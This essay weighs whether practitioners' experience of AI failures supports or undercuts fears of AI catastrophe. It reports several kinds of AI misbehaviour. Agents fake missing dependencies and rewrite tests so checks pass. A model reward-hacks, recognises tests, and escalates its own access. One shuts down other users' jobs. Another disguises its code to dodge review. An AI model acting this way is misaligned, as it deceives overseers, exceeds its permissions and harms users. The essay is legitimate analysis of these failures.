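# Hands-on experience with AI failures and practitioners' judgments of AI risk

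## What counts as hands-on experience of AI, and what it is said to show

People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is. Much of the dispute concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People on both sides appeal to hands-on experience. They think working with the systems taught them something outsiders do not know.

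Practitioners are people whose regular work is building, training, testing or deploying AI systems. Some spend their days repairing software that fails on small surprises, and they find talk of catastrophe absurd. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). Others work closely with the strongest models and come away alarmed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes such alarm at the two AI companies. Does either reaction reflect real knowledge of the risk, or mainly what each person happened to see and remembers best?

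### Four kinds of contact

"Hands-on" covers at least four different activities: debugging deployed products, training models, red-teaming them, and using the strongest models every day. One person may do several of these in a week, but they see a different sample of what AI systems do in each.

An engineer who debugs a deployed product usually sees a model working under tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the respondents, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot, and about 68% of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The teams said they deliberately gave up capability to keep control. Their hardest problem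 was reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time. Most of the interviewed teams used the best commercial models then available, but in narrow workflows that ruled out long independent runs, and the events that came to the engineers' attention were mostly breakdowns.

People who train models see behaviour that customers may never see. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts. Trainers can read the logs of attempts that went wrong in many different ways, including reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that staff found and fixed many faulty training tasks beforehand but missed some, and then saw the model escalate its own access when something blocked it. Trainers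 also see a biased sample, because a model in training is not quite the model that people later use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model's awareness of being graded rose during training and was lower in deployment.

A red team is a group that a developer asks to find a model's dangerous or faulty behaviour, usually before release. Its members choose inputs because they might produce such behaviour, so their sample is the least typical of the four and, for some purposes, the most useful. A transcript of a model helping with a cyberattack shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen among ordinary users, unless the tester also counted the failed attempts. Anthropic described the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that went on general release with extra safeguards, as "extremely difficult (though not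 impossible)" to break. A tester who had found one of the rare ways to break them might well think worse of them than that description suggests. Test results are also harder to interpret because models can recognise tests. The same document describes significant rates of such awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

Another kind of hands-on experience is daily use of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. It counts here as close use when it is long and varied and goes beyond demonstrations and published test scores. Close use shows what a model can do when it is given real work and left alone for a while, which a ten-step workflow cannot show. Access to frontier models is very uneven. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview first among its own staff and then to a small set of customers, so for a time almost nobody else could form an impression of it. People can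 also wrongly believe they are using a frontier model. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would assume.

Close use has its own distortions, because users pick the tasks, tell colleagues about the surprising results, and may not check them. In the first weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and reported, in a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic added that it had followed up only positive claims, which biases the exercise because nobody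 looked for contributions that staff had missed.

Anthropic distinguishes between these kinds of contact. Its assessment of Mythos Preview draws separately on internal pilot use, monitoring of training, a dedicated audit of the model's behaviour, and experience with earlier models.

### Four judgments

A practitioner who says that AI is or is not dangerous may be relying on any of four judgments, and hands-on experience is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

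Hands-on experience most directly shows what a system does now. Someone who has used a model for months on one kind of work can report reliably on how it performs on that work, but less reliably on other work or other models.

Forecasting what AI systems will do in a year or two requires knowing how fast they are changing as well as what they do now. Estimating that rate means comparing models over time, which someone who joined the field with the current generation cannot do from memory. Anthropic distinguished present risk from future risk when it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring and security processes, and judged them tolerable for a model of that ability but below the standard that more capable successors would require.

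The claim that human-level AI is near is a larger forecast, and a vaguer one because people mean different things by "human-level AI". The term commonly means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Two engineers can agree on every observed success and failure and still disagree about whether such a system is near, because one thinks more of the same methods will fix the remaining failures and the other thinks a new idea is needed.

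Whether such AI would be catastrophic is a separate question, which depends on what the systems would aim at, what people would let them control, and whether anyone could stop them. Anthropic says it would consider serious harm from a model's own actions very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and humans reviewed all their work. It would be more concerned if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, and the likelihood of harm would then depend on how prone the models were to harmful behaviour and how well people monitored them. An observation about what AI can do now is therefore relevant to the argument about catastrophe, but only together with several other premises.

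People often skip the premises, concluding from a chatbot's silly mistake that no AI could ever threaten anyone, or from watching a model finish a week's work in an hour that humanity has little time left. Judgments about timing and danger can also combine in other ways. Someone can consistently think that human-level AI is close and will be safe, or that it is decades off and that weaker systems could do terrible damage before then if people connected them to the wrong things.

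### One broken build

Even a simple observation of what an AI system did can support opposite interpretations. For example, a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits software and runs commands on its own, to get a program to build. The build assembles the program from its source code and the outside components it depends on, then runs automatic checks. One component is missing, so the agent writes an empty stand-in with the same name. The checks pass, and the agent reports success. The next morning the program crashes because the stand-in doesn't do what the missing component was supposed to do.

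People who work with these agents routinely see broken builds. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 changes that five coding agents had proposed to public software projects. Project maintainers accepted 71% of them. The researchers read a sample of 600 rejected changes and found that 99 had failed the project's automatic builds or tests, while the agent had ignored or misunderstood a reviewer's instructions in only 9.

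On one reading, the stand-in shows weakness, because the agent did not understand what the component was for and a competent junior programmer would have asked. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) interprets failed builds similarly, as a sign that agents often lack enough information about how a project's tests work, and suggests that clearer guidelines might help. An engineer who fixes several such mistakes a week could reasonably doubt that this technology will soon outwit people.

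The other reading starts from the agent's success in working out what the checks measured and producing exactly that. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes experiments on this behaviour, in which a rule against replacing missing components reduced the fabrication without preventing it, and some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues many related behaviours, including rewriting the tests, changing the expected answers, and tailoring code to the particular examples the agent can see. Someone who reads the event this way worries about the same habit in a more capable system with more important checks to satisfy.

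Anthropic recorded a more damaging incident that fits both readings. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job on a shared server, and it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. The *claude mythos preview system card* calls this "reckless" behaviour, but notes that the company uses the word loosely to mean that a model appears to ignore constraints on its actions.

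### Failure of ability and failure of aim

The two readings of the broken build correspond to a distinction that researchers have tried to define precisely. A failure of ability occurs when a system cannot do the task, and a failure of aim occurs when it competently does something other than what people wanted.

A standard example of a failure of aim comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent in a video game where a coin always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but went to the wrong spot. Blundering into the obstacles would have been a failure of ability. The paper suggests that failures of aim may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

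*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) turns the idea into a test with two conditions. In the new situation, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit a different goal. If it lacks those capabilities, the failure is one of ability. The paper calls this definition provisional because it is hard to say what it means for a neural network to "have" a capability it is not using.

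Progress in AI tends to fix failures of ability but may worsen failures of aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. A practitioner who confuses the two kinds of failure will therefore misjudge how the problem is likely to change as models improve.

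It is hard to classify an AI failure as a wrong aim or a lack of ability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the example of a medical system that learned to call tumours malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph. The system had become good at detecting rulers, which looks like a wrong aim, and this made it bad at detecting cancer, which looks like a lack of ability. More reassuringly, the review adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong aim makes it useless.

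People who train models have to decide how to classify the behaviour they see. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, lists many categories for sorting its logs. Code that suppresses an error message instead of fixing the cause counts towards a verdict of reward hacking. If an agent claims that the tests passed when the log contains no passing run, the trainers note it but don't count it towards that verdict. Anthropic's classification is also open to argument, since it treats what seems to be a problem of honesty as a shortfall in research skill. Its *System Card* lists, among the shortcomings of Mythos 5 relative to human researchers, a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

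Repeating a task can help show whether a failure is consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error using a formula from statistics, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the attempts, and variance is the scatter between them. If the coding agent fabricated the missing component in nearly every one of 30 runs, its error would be mostly bias. If it failed in a different way each time, the error would be mostly variance. The researchers treat bias as a sign that a system is consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and variance as a sign of something closer to an industrial accident. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

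But the match with aim and ability is imperfect. A model that has never learned a fact will make the same mistake 30 times without aiming at anything. Developers also normally see a mistake in only one run before they fix it and move on.

### Knowledge and memory

Four terms from philosophy and psychology recur in arguments about what such a developer has learned.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person gains by practice and cannot fully put into words, or what Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, described as "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and years of seeing patients improve a doctor's ability to recognise diseases in ways that a textbook could not. Polanyi also observed that a skilled person may hold an entirely wrong theory of the skill and still perform it perfectly well. An engineer's sense that a model is about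 to go wrong could be knowledge of this kind, and so could be sound even if the engineer explains it wrongly.

Salience is how strongly something stands out in attention or memory, whatever its value as evidence. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) remark in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that seeing a house burn probably raises one's sense of the danger of fire more than reading about a fire in the local paper. A failure that ruined a product launch is salient, and so is the first time a model solved a problem its user had been stuck on for a month.

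The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when people estimate the risk of heart attack by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. Tversky and Kahneman consider it useful on the whole, since people generally recall common things faster than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, such as their salience or the person's job. Someone who debugs for a living, for example, has many failures to recall.

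The recency effect is the tendency to give the latest experiences more weight than their value as evidence warrants. Drivers who have just passed an overturned car feel for a while that accidents are more likely, although the roads are no more dangerous than before. With AI, however, new models arrive every few months, so a session from last week is better evidence about current models than one from last year. Giving the recent session more weight is an error only if the extra weight exceeds what this difference justifies.

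## The case that people who debug AI systems have reason to dismiss catastrophe

In 2015 the news site Fusion asked Andrew Ng about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. Speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", he said in the interview, which Splinter carries, that he saw no realistic path from the software they wrote to software that would "turn evil". He said such an AI might exist in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which he wasn't working on either.

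This first version was about Ng's own choice of work. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter pointed out that Ng had not called the worry foolish, only said that he didn't know how to make progress on it. Another replied that Ng had chosen to compare it to a problem that really would be absurd to work on.

Ng's later versions of the Mars comparison were broader. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer on the question site Quora, he applied it to anyone worrying about "evil superintelligence" and added that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". By March 2016 he was calling the danger "killer robots". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he did not object to other people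 forming committees to study them but did not want to sit on one. A year later, according to Lynch (2017), he told a Stanford audience that worrying about killer robots was "a little bit like" worrying about Mars. An engineer needs much more evidence to say that nobody should worry about a problem than to say that he has no useful ideas about it.

The argument behind the joke has four steps. AI systems fail in ways that show they lack some mechanism that human intelligence depends on. Outsiders miss this because they see an impressive performance and assume the system has the competence a person would need to produce it. Nobody knows a route from systems like these to one that could destroy or overpower humanity. Effort spent on that danger now would therefore do more good elsewhere, above all on harms that are already visible.

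### Missing mechanisms

People who debug software learn to ask whether a fault is an isolated mistake or a sign that the program is missing a part. A patch or more data will fix an isolated mistake, but if a part is missing, new failures keep appearing wherever the program depends on it.

In 2015, Ng used translation as an example. Machines had been trained on nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

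Ten years later he had a different example. In a November 2025 letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2025), Ng wrote that he used AI every day to build things he could not have built a year before. He also called it "still incredibly dumb". He would not trust a frontier large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots, to prioritise his calendar, screen résumés or order his lunch on its own. One of his teams had built a decent résumé screener, but only after a lot of customisation. Part of the trouble, he thought, was that engineers have few tools, and only inefficient ones, for getting a model to learn from feedback and repeated exposure to one task. He put AI that can do any intellectual task a human can at decades away or longer. He still expected a wait of decades in February 2026, as PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported.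 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for such a system.)

Yann LeCun makes a more specific diagnosis. LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind much of modern computer vision. He thinks that LLMs lack a world model, meaning a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts what state will follow:

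next state = f(current state, action)

A system with a good predictive model can plan by comparing the predicted results of possible actions and choosing the one that best serves its goal. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said in an April talk that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. On this account, a coding agent that puts an empty stand-in where a component should be cannot predict how the program will run the next morning. LeCun said LLMs fool people because they handle language well, and he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference later that year, he granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but called them useless on real-world signals such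 as industrial sensor data.

These diagnoses could correctly identify something that people have and machines lack, yet still mislead engineers about what the machines would be unable to do without it. Translation is an example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are themselves sceptical of catastrophe, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that language models had made a translation program relatively trivial to build. The new models still had the oddity that Ng noticed, since they too needed enormous amounts of text, but it turned out not to matter much for translation.

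### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976 and has built humanoid robots since 1992, bases his version of the argument on how people judge one another. If a stranger does a somersault, we can safely assume they can also cross a room with a towel on the floor. The somersault is good evidence of general competence in a person, but machines often have one impressive skill without the general competence.

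Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls the dancing and somersaulting of humanoid robots "theater". He writes that developers have practised each routine on the exact floor and walls shown in the video, and that the robot does no real-time sensing. He proposes a more everyday test that a nine-year-old can pass: climbing out of a van, finding the way up an unfamiliar staircase to a dark porch, and leaving a package in a bin of an unfamiliar design. He had seen no laboratory demonstration remotely like this. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still thought that robots were not much closer. He wrote that he could "say this with conviction" because one of his companies had put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

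Brooks thinks that language models invite the same mistake, because they respond to a question with something that "sounds like an answer" but may not be one. He first used ChatGPT when he was moving a piece of software to Apple's M1 chips. Its response detailed which library functions to call and with what arguments. The names fitted the conventions he knew from Apple's other software, but the functions did not exist. When he asked for their documentation, he got an apology and an admission that there were no such functions. He says later coding assistants do not cause this problem, and he credits them with real progress in a narrow field.

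Sometimes a machine performs well partly because people are helping it out of sight. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked intersections across the city. The company explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a human for confirmation first. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. On an ordinary day, a passenger sees only a car driving itself, but an engineer at the company knows about the remote staff and the gig workers who go out to shut doors that customers leave open.

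This is real knowledge and a good reason to discount demonstrations, but it supports dismissing catastrophe only if a catastrophe would require the abilities these systems lack. A system that cannot carry a parcel up an unfamiliar staircase may still write software well enough to break into computers, and LeCun's own list of what LLMs can do includes writing code. Brooks's best evidence comes from robots in messy homes, while many of the worrying scenarios involve software running in data centres.

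### No known route

Ng has gone furthest in putting a number on the danger. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, said that he had talked to many of the leading people worried about extinction and still could not see a plausible path. He recommended listing the steps that a catastrophe would require, estimating each and multiplying. His illustration, covering the next hundred years, had three steps:

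- One of the world's top AI systems adopts, deliberately or by accident, a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 gives one in ten million. He noted that at that rate, this cause would end humanity about once in a billion years on average.

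Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but the method is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a top system has picked up a terrible goal and its makers have missed it, rival systems built by similar methods may well have the same fault, so the chance that they raise no alarm could be far higher than 1 in 100. The result is also very sensitive to the estimates, and someone who thinks each step is ten times more likely gets one in 10,000. The product covers only one scenario, so the total risk must also include others.

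Hands-on experience helps with only part of this calculation. Someone who trains models has seen how often they pick up goals nobody intended, but has no special insight into the safeguards on nuclear weapons and not much into whether competing companies would notice a rogue system in time.

Even on the first step, Ng mostly offered evidence about ability. He wrote that today's systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But a system may know what people want and still do something else, as the coding agents did when they broke a rule just after quoting it. His earlier remarks have a related weakness, because in 2015 and 2017 he tied the danger to AI becoming sentient, meaning able to have experiences, and turning evil. The game-playing agent that ran skilfully to the wrong spot was neither sentient nor evil, and researchers' concern about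 AI pursuing the wrong aim doesn't depend on it being either.

### Slow deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a reassuring conclusion without claiming that AI is stupid. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They argue that improving AI methods, building useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them are separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the limits are tightest where mistakes do the most harm.

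One of Narayanan and Kapoor's cases will be familiar to anyone who has put a model into service. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs in the tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a gap between capability and reliability. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because nobody could let them crash freely.

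They conclude from this that people will have many chances to catch problems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that the argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, and say that readers won over by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. They write that controlling AI without first making its goals trustworthy is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". People in charge of AI strategy in various industries told them that the framework fitted their own experience "in the trenches".

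Of the arguments in this section, this one makes the best use of what practitioners know. They know how long it takes to make a system dependable, and the teams imposed this kind of limit when they stopped most of their agents after ten steps for a human check.

The limits depend on somebody choosing to impose them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a counterexample in which a major website released an untested update of its built-in AI, which called itself "MechaHitler" and misbehaved for hours. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a chatbot posting insults is not a high-stakes use in their sense. They would find it harder to answer cases in which trouble begins inside the developer, before a product exists, as when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview shut down other people's jobs on a shared server. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*,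 argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about the limits of AI at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

### Present harms, and the motives of those who warn

Ng's bigger worry in 2015 was that machines might take jobs much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he suggested a basic income, or paying people to study. By 2017 he was complaining that talk of evil AI served to "whitewash" job displacement, and he said Silicon Valley should own up to it.

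His view of jobs has since changed. "There will be no AI jobpocalypse," he wrote in The Batch (2026) in May, citing strong hiring of software engineers and a US unemployment rate of 4.3%. He still accepted that AI was changing many people's work and that this was hard on them. But he now saw stories of mass unemployment, like stories of extinction, as exaggerations that suit AI companies because they make the product sound powerful. He can therefore no longer cite job loss, which had been his main example of a more urgent problem that worry about extinction crowds out. He can still cite the unsafe medical devices, unfair lending software and disinformation named in his Senate statement, and its claim that fear of extinction was putting students off the field.

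Ng's complaint about the industry's motives has become a larger part of his case. In September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Ng called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Constantin adds that her outlet's own reporting had found imitation rather than coordination in the wave of posts after the resignation. Fortune (2025) reported a similar suspicion among many researchers, who saw company leaders' claims of imminent human-level AI as marketing.

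Sceptics have financial interests too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative he recommends. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) describes an interview in which Jensen Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales depend on the AI boom continuing. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If so, Ng and LeCun also lose the authority they claim from building the systems.

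A narrower rule works better, which is to give practitioners' claims more weight when they concern things the practitioners have seen in their own work. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the resigning researcher's forecast but accepts that the researcher's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a position to report what people there think. Marcus says other claims fall outside the researcher's expertise. The same rule applies to a sceptic such as Ng, who is a good witness on how much customisation a résumé screener needs, but whose word carries less weight on why other people say they are afraid.

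### Distance and felt difficulty

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputes the inference that a problem is not worth working on because it is far away. He argues that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship and calculated that it would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, repeats the example in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). He adds that anyone who proposed waiting should be able to produce a schedule of what work should begin when.

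Ng could fairly object to Russell's example that the astronomers know the ship exists and when it will arrive, while nobody knows whether or when dangerous AI will arrive. But Russell's request is modest, because research into control can begin before the date is known. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the 2014 warning he made with Hawking and others that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Ng's strongest point in 2015 was that he could not see what productive work would look like. Yudkowsky cited three published research agendas in reply, and researchers have since run experiments on real systems that pursue the wrong goal, including the game with the coin.

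Yudkowsky's other argument is about the feeling of difficulty. He wrote that heads of AI laboratories usually gave three reasons in popular articles for thinking AGI was decades off. They did not know how to build it with present technology. They knew from long hours of work how hard it was to get even today's results. And they spent a lot of time with AI systems and saw how stupid the systems still were.

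He replies that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, and he cites Wilbur Wright on flight and Enrico Fermi on nuclear fission. Progress also depends on whoever knows most, so an engineer with average knowledge of the field, who has not heard what the leading project has just worked out, will underestimate how much has been solved.

His answer about hard work is the most interesting for practitioners. He estimated in 2017 that one computer-science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Better tools make difficult work routine, but employers pay engineers at the frontier to do whatever is still difficult. Their work therefore feels about equally hard every year, however fast the field is moving, so they can't use that feeling to judge how far away advanced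 AI is.

The same reasoning applies, with some qualification, to the stupidity of AI systems. Engineers spend their time on what the current model gets wrong, and once they fix a failure they move on to the next. They could keep seeing stupid mistakes every day even as those mistakes shifted from simple tasks to very hard ones. Practitioners can correct for this by recording which mistakes have disappeared, since memory alone is unlikely to be enough.

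Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence did not come from any model of how the field would develop.

### What the sceptic can answer

On the first day of 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored it every year since. By his own account it has held up well, and where he was wrong, he mostly expected things to arrive a little too soon. He does the scoring himself, and he sometimes has to decide whether what arrived is what he had meant. Still, a record like this shows that long experience can give someone a sense of how slowly machines move from the laboratory into daily life. Experience has helped him less in foreseeing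 inventions. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear no earlier than 2023, but he admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs.

A second answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe. Ng told the Senate forum that most arguments for extinction come down to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove it can't. He said he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* makes a similar case against that essay's claim that people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. The commenter says superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the probability for any particular one is very small unless there is evidence to raise it. That is a reasonable starting point, but the probability should be higher for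 a decade in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence, as LeCun says they are doing, than for one in which nobody is trying.

How much evidence is needed also depends on the proposed action. Ng was arguing against licensing rules that he thought would crush open-source software, and a government should have solid evidence before imposing such rules. Paying some researchers to study how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals requires much less evidence. Ng himself asked the Senate to fund agencies that would work out realistic AI risk scenarios and estimate their odds.

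Yudkowsky's argument works against an engineer who says only that the job is hard. The best answer to it is that LeCun claims a mechanism is missing. He says a system trained mainly on text will not learn to predict the results of its actions in the physical world, however hard people work at it. He would be wrong if LLM-based systems began to plan reliably in unfamiliar physical settings, while years of failure despite much more training would count in his favour.

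Even if he is right that today's methods will not be enough, that does not support "hundreds of years", because researchers might find better ones sooner. LeCun is looking for them now. He told the audience at Brown that within five years, at best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence, though he expected the rest to take a while. In the same Quora answer as his remark about Mars, Ng wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a technological breakthrough, "but none of us can predict when there will be ...".

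## The case that everyday failures are themselves a warning

Some people look at the same failures that Ng and Brooks do and conclude there is reason to worry. One group fears that organisations will put unreliable systems in charge of things that matter. Another fears that otherwise competent systems will pursue the wrong aims. These problems need different remedies, and some people who worry about the first have little patience with worries about the second.

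### Unreliable systems with authority

Michigan's MIDAS program, which looked for fraudulent unemployment claims, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, whose claim was among them, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with Russell's case and then analyses 283 incidents between 2012 and 2021 in which a product sold as AI or "data-driven" caused harm because it didn't work.

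Some of these products were meant to do the impossible, such as detect criminality from a person's face. Others had bad designs, broke down in conditions their makers had not foreseen, or could not do what the seller claimed. Idaho used a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities. The formula was based on a third of the historical records, because the state had thrown out the rest as faulty. The officials who heard appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results.

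On this view, the brittleness that reassures Ng is the hazard, because even a crude program can ruin someone's life if an agency acts on its output. The incidents also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. For example, New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Raji and colleagues drew on a list compiled by journalists, so it is good evidence of how such failures happen but can't reliably show how common they are.

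Raji and colleagues call the fear of humans losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. Their argument is fair for the products they studied, but not for systems that already write software well.

Seven years earlier, the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (2015) had connected ordinary unreliability to larger dangers in *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They wrote that an autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks" if it had access to equipment for making biological molecules, or to a large part of the world's financial markets, without careful human oversight. They listed programming errors first among the near-term risks. Engineers know how to validate autopilot software, but it is harder to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data, especially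 in new situations. In an accompanying video, Dietterich gave the example of a medical system whose patient has a new disease. Having a person ready to take over may not help much, since airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood the situation.

The current version of this argument comes partly from sceptics of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the researchers behind Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. They scored the consistency of results on each task as

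consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36, because its user cannot tell which attempt will be the bad one.

Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on simulated customer-service work and hardly at all on a more open-ended set of tasks. Many models still made mistakes when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. However, the newest models broke far fewer of the rules they had been given, and most of the remaining violations were not severe.

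Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate far too low to verify by running each task five times.

Everyday failures are a strong argument for testing systems before giving them authority. The argument extends to catastrophe only if we also assume that somebody will connect an unreliable system to something that can kill on a huge scale, without independent safeguards.

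Better reliability would not remove the second group's fear. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits while pursuing a goal its users never wanted.

### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, described the best-known example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had been training an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player is supposed to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats.

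The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark and used the points as the agent's reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It learned to turn in a wide circle and reach each target just as it came back. Although the agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish.

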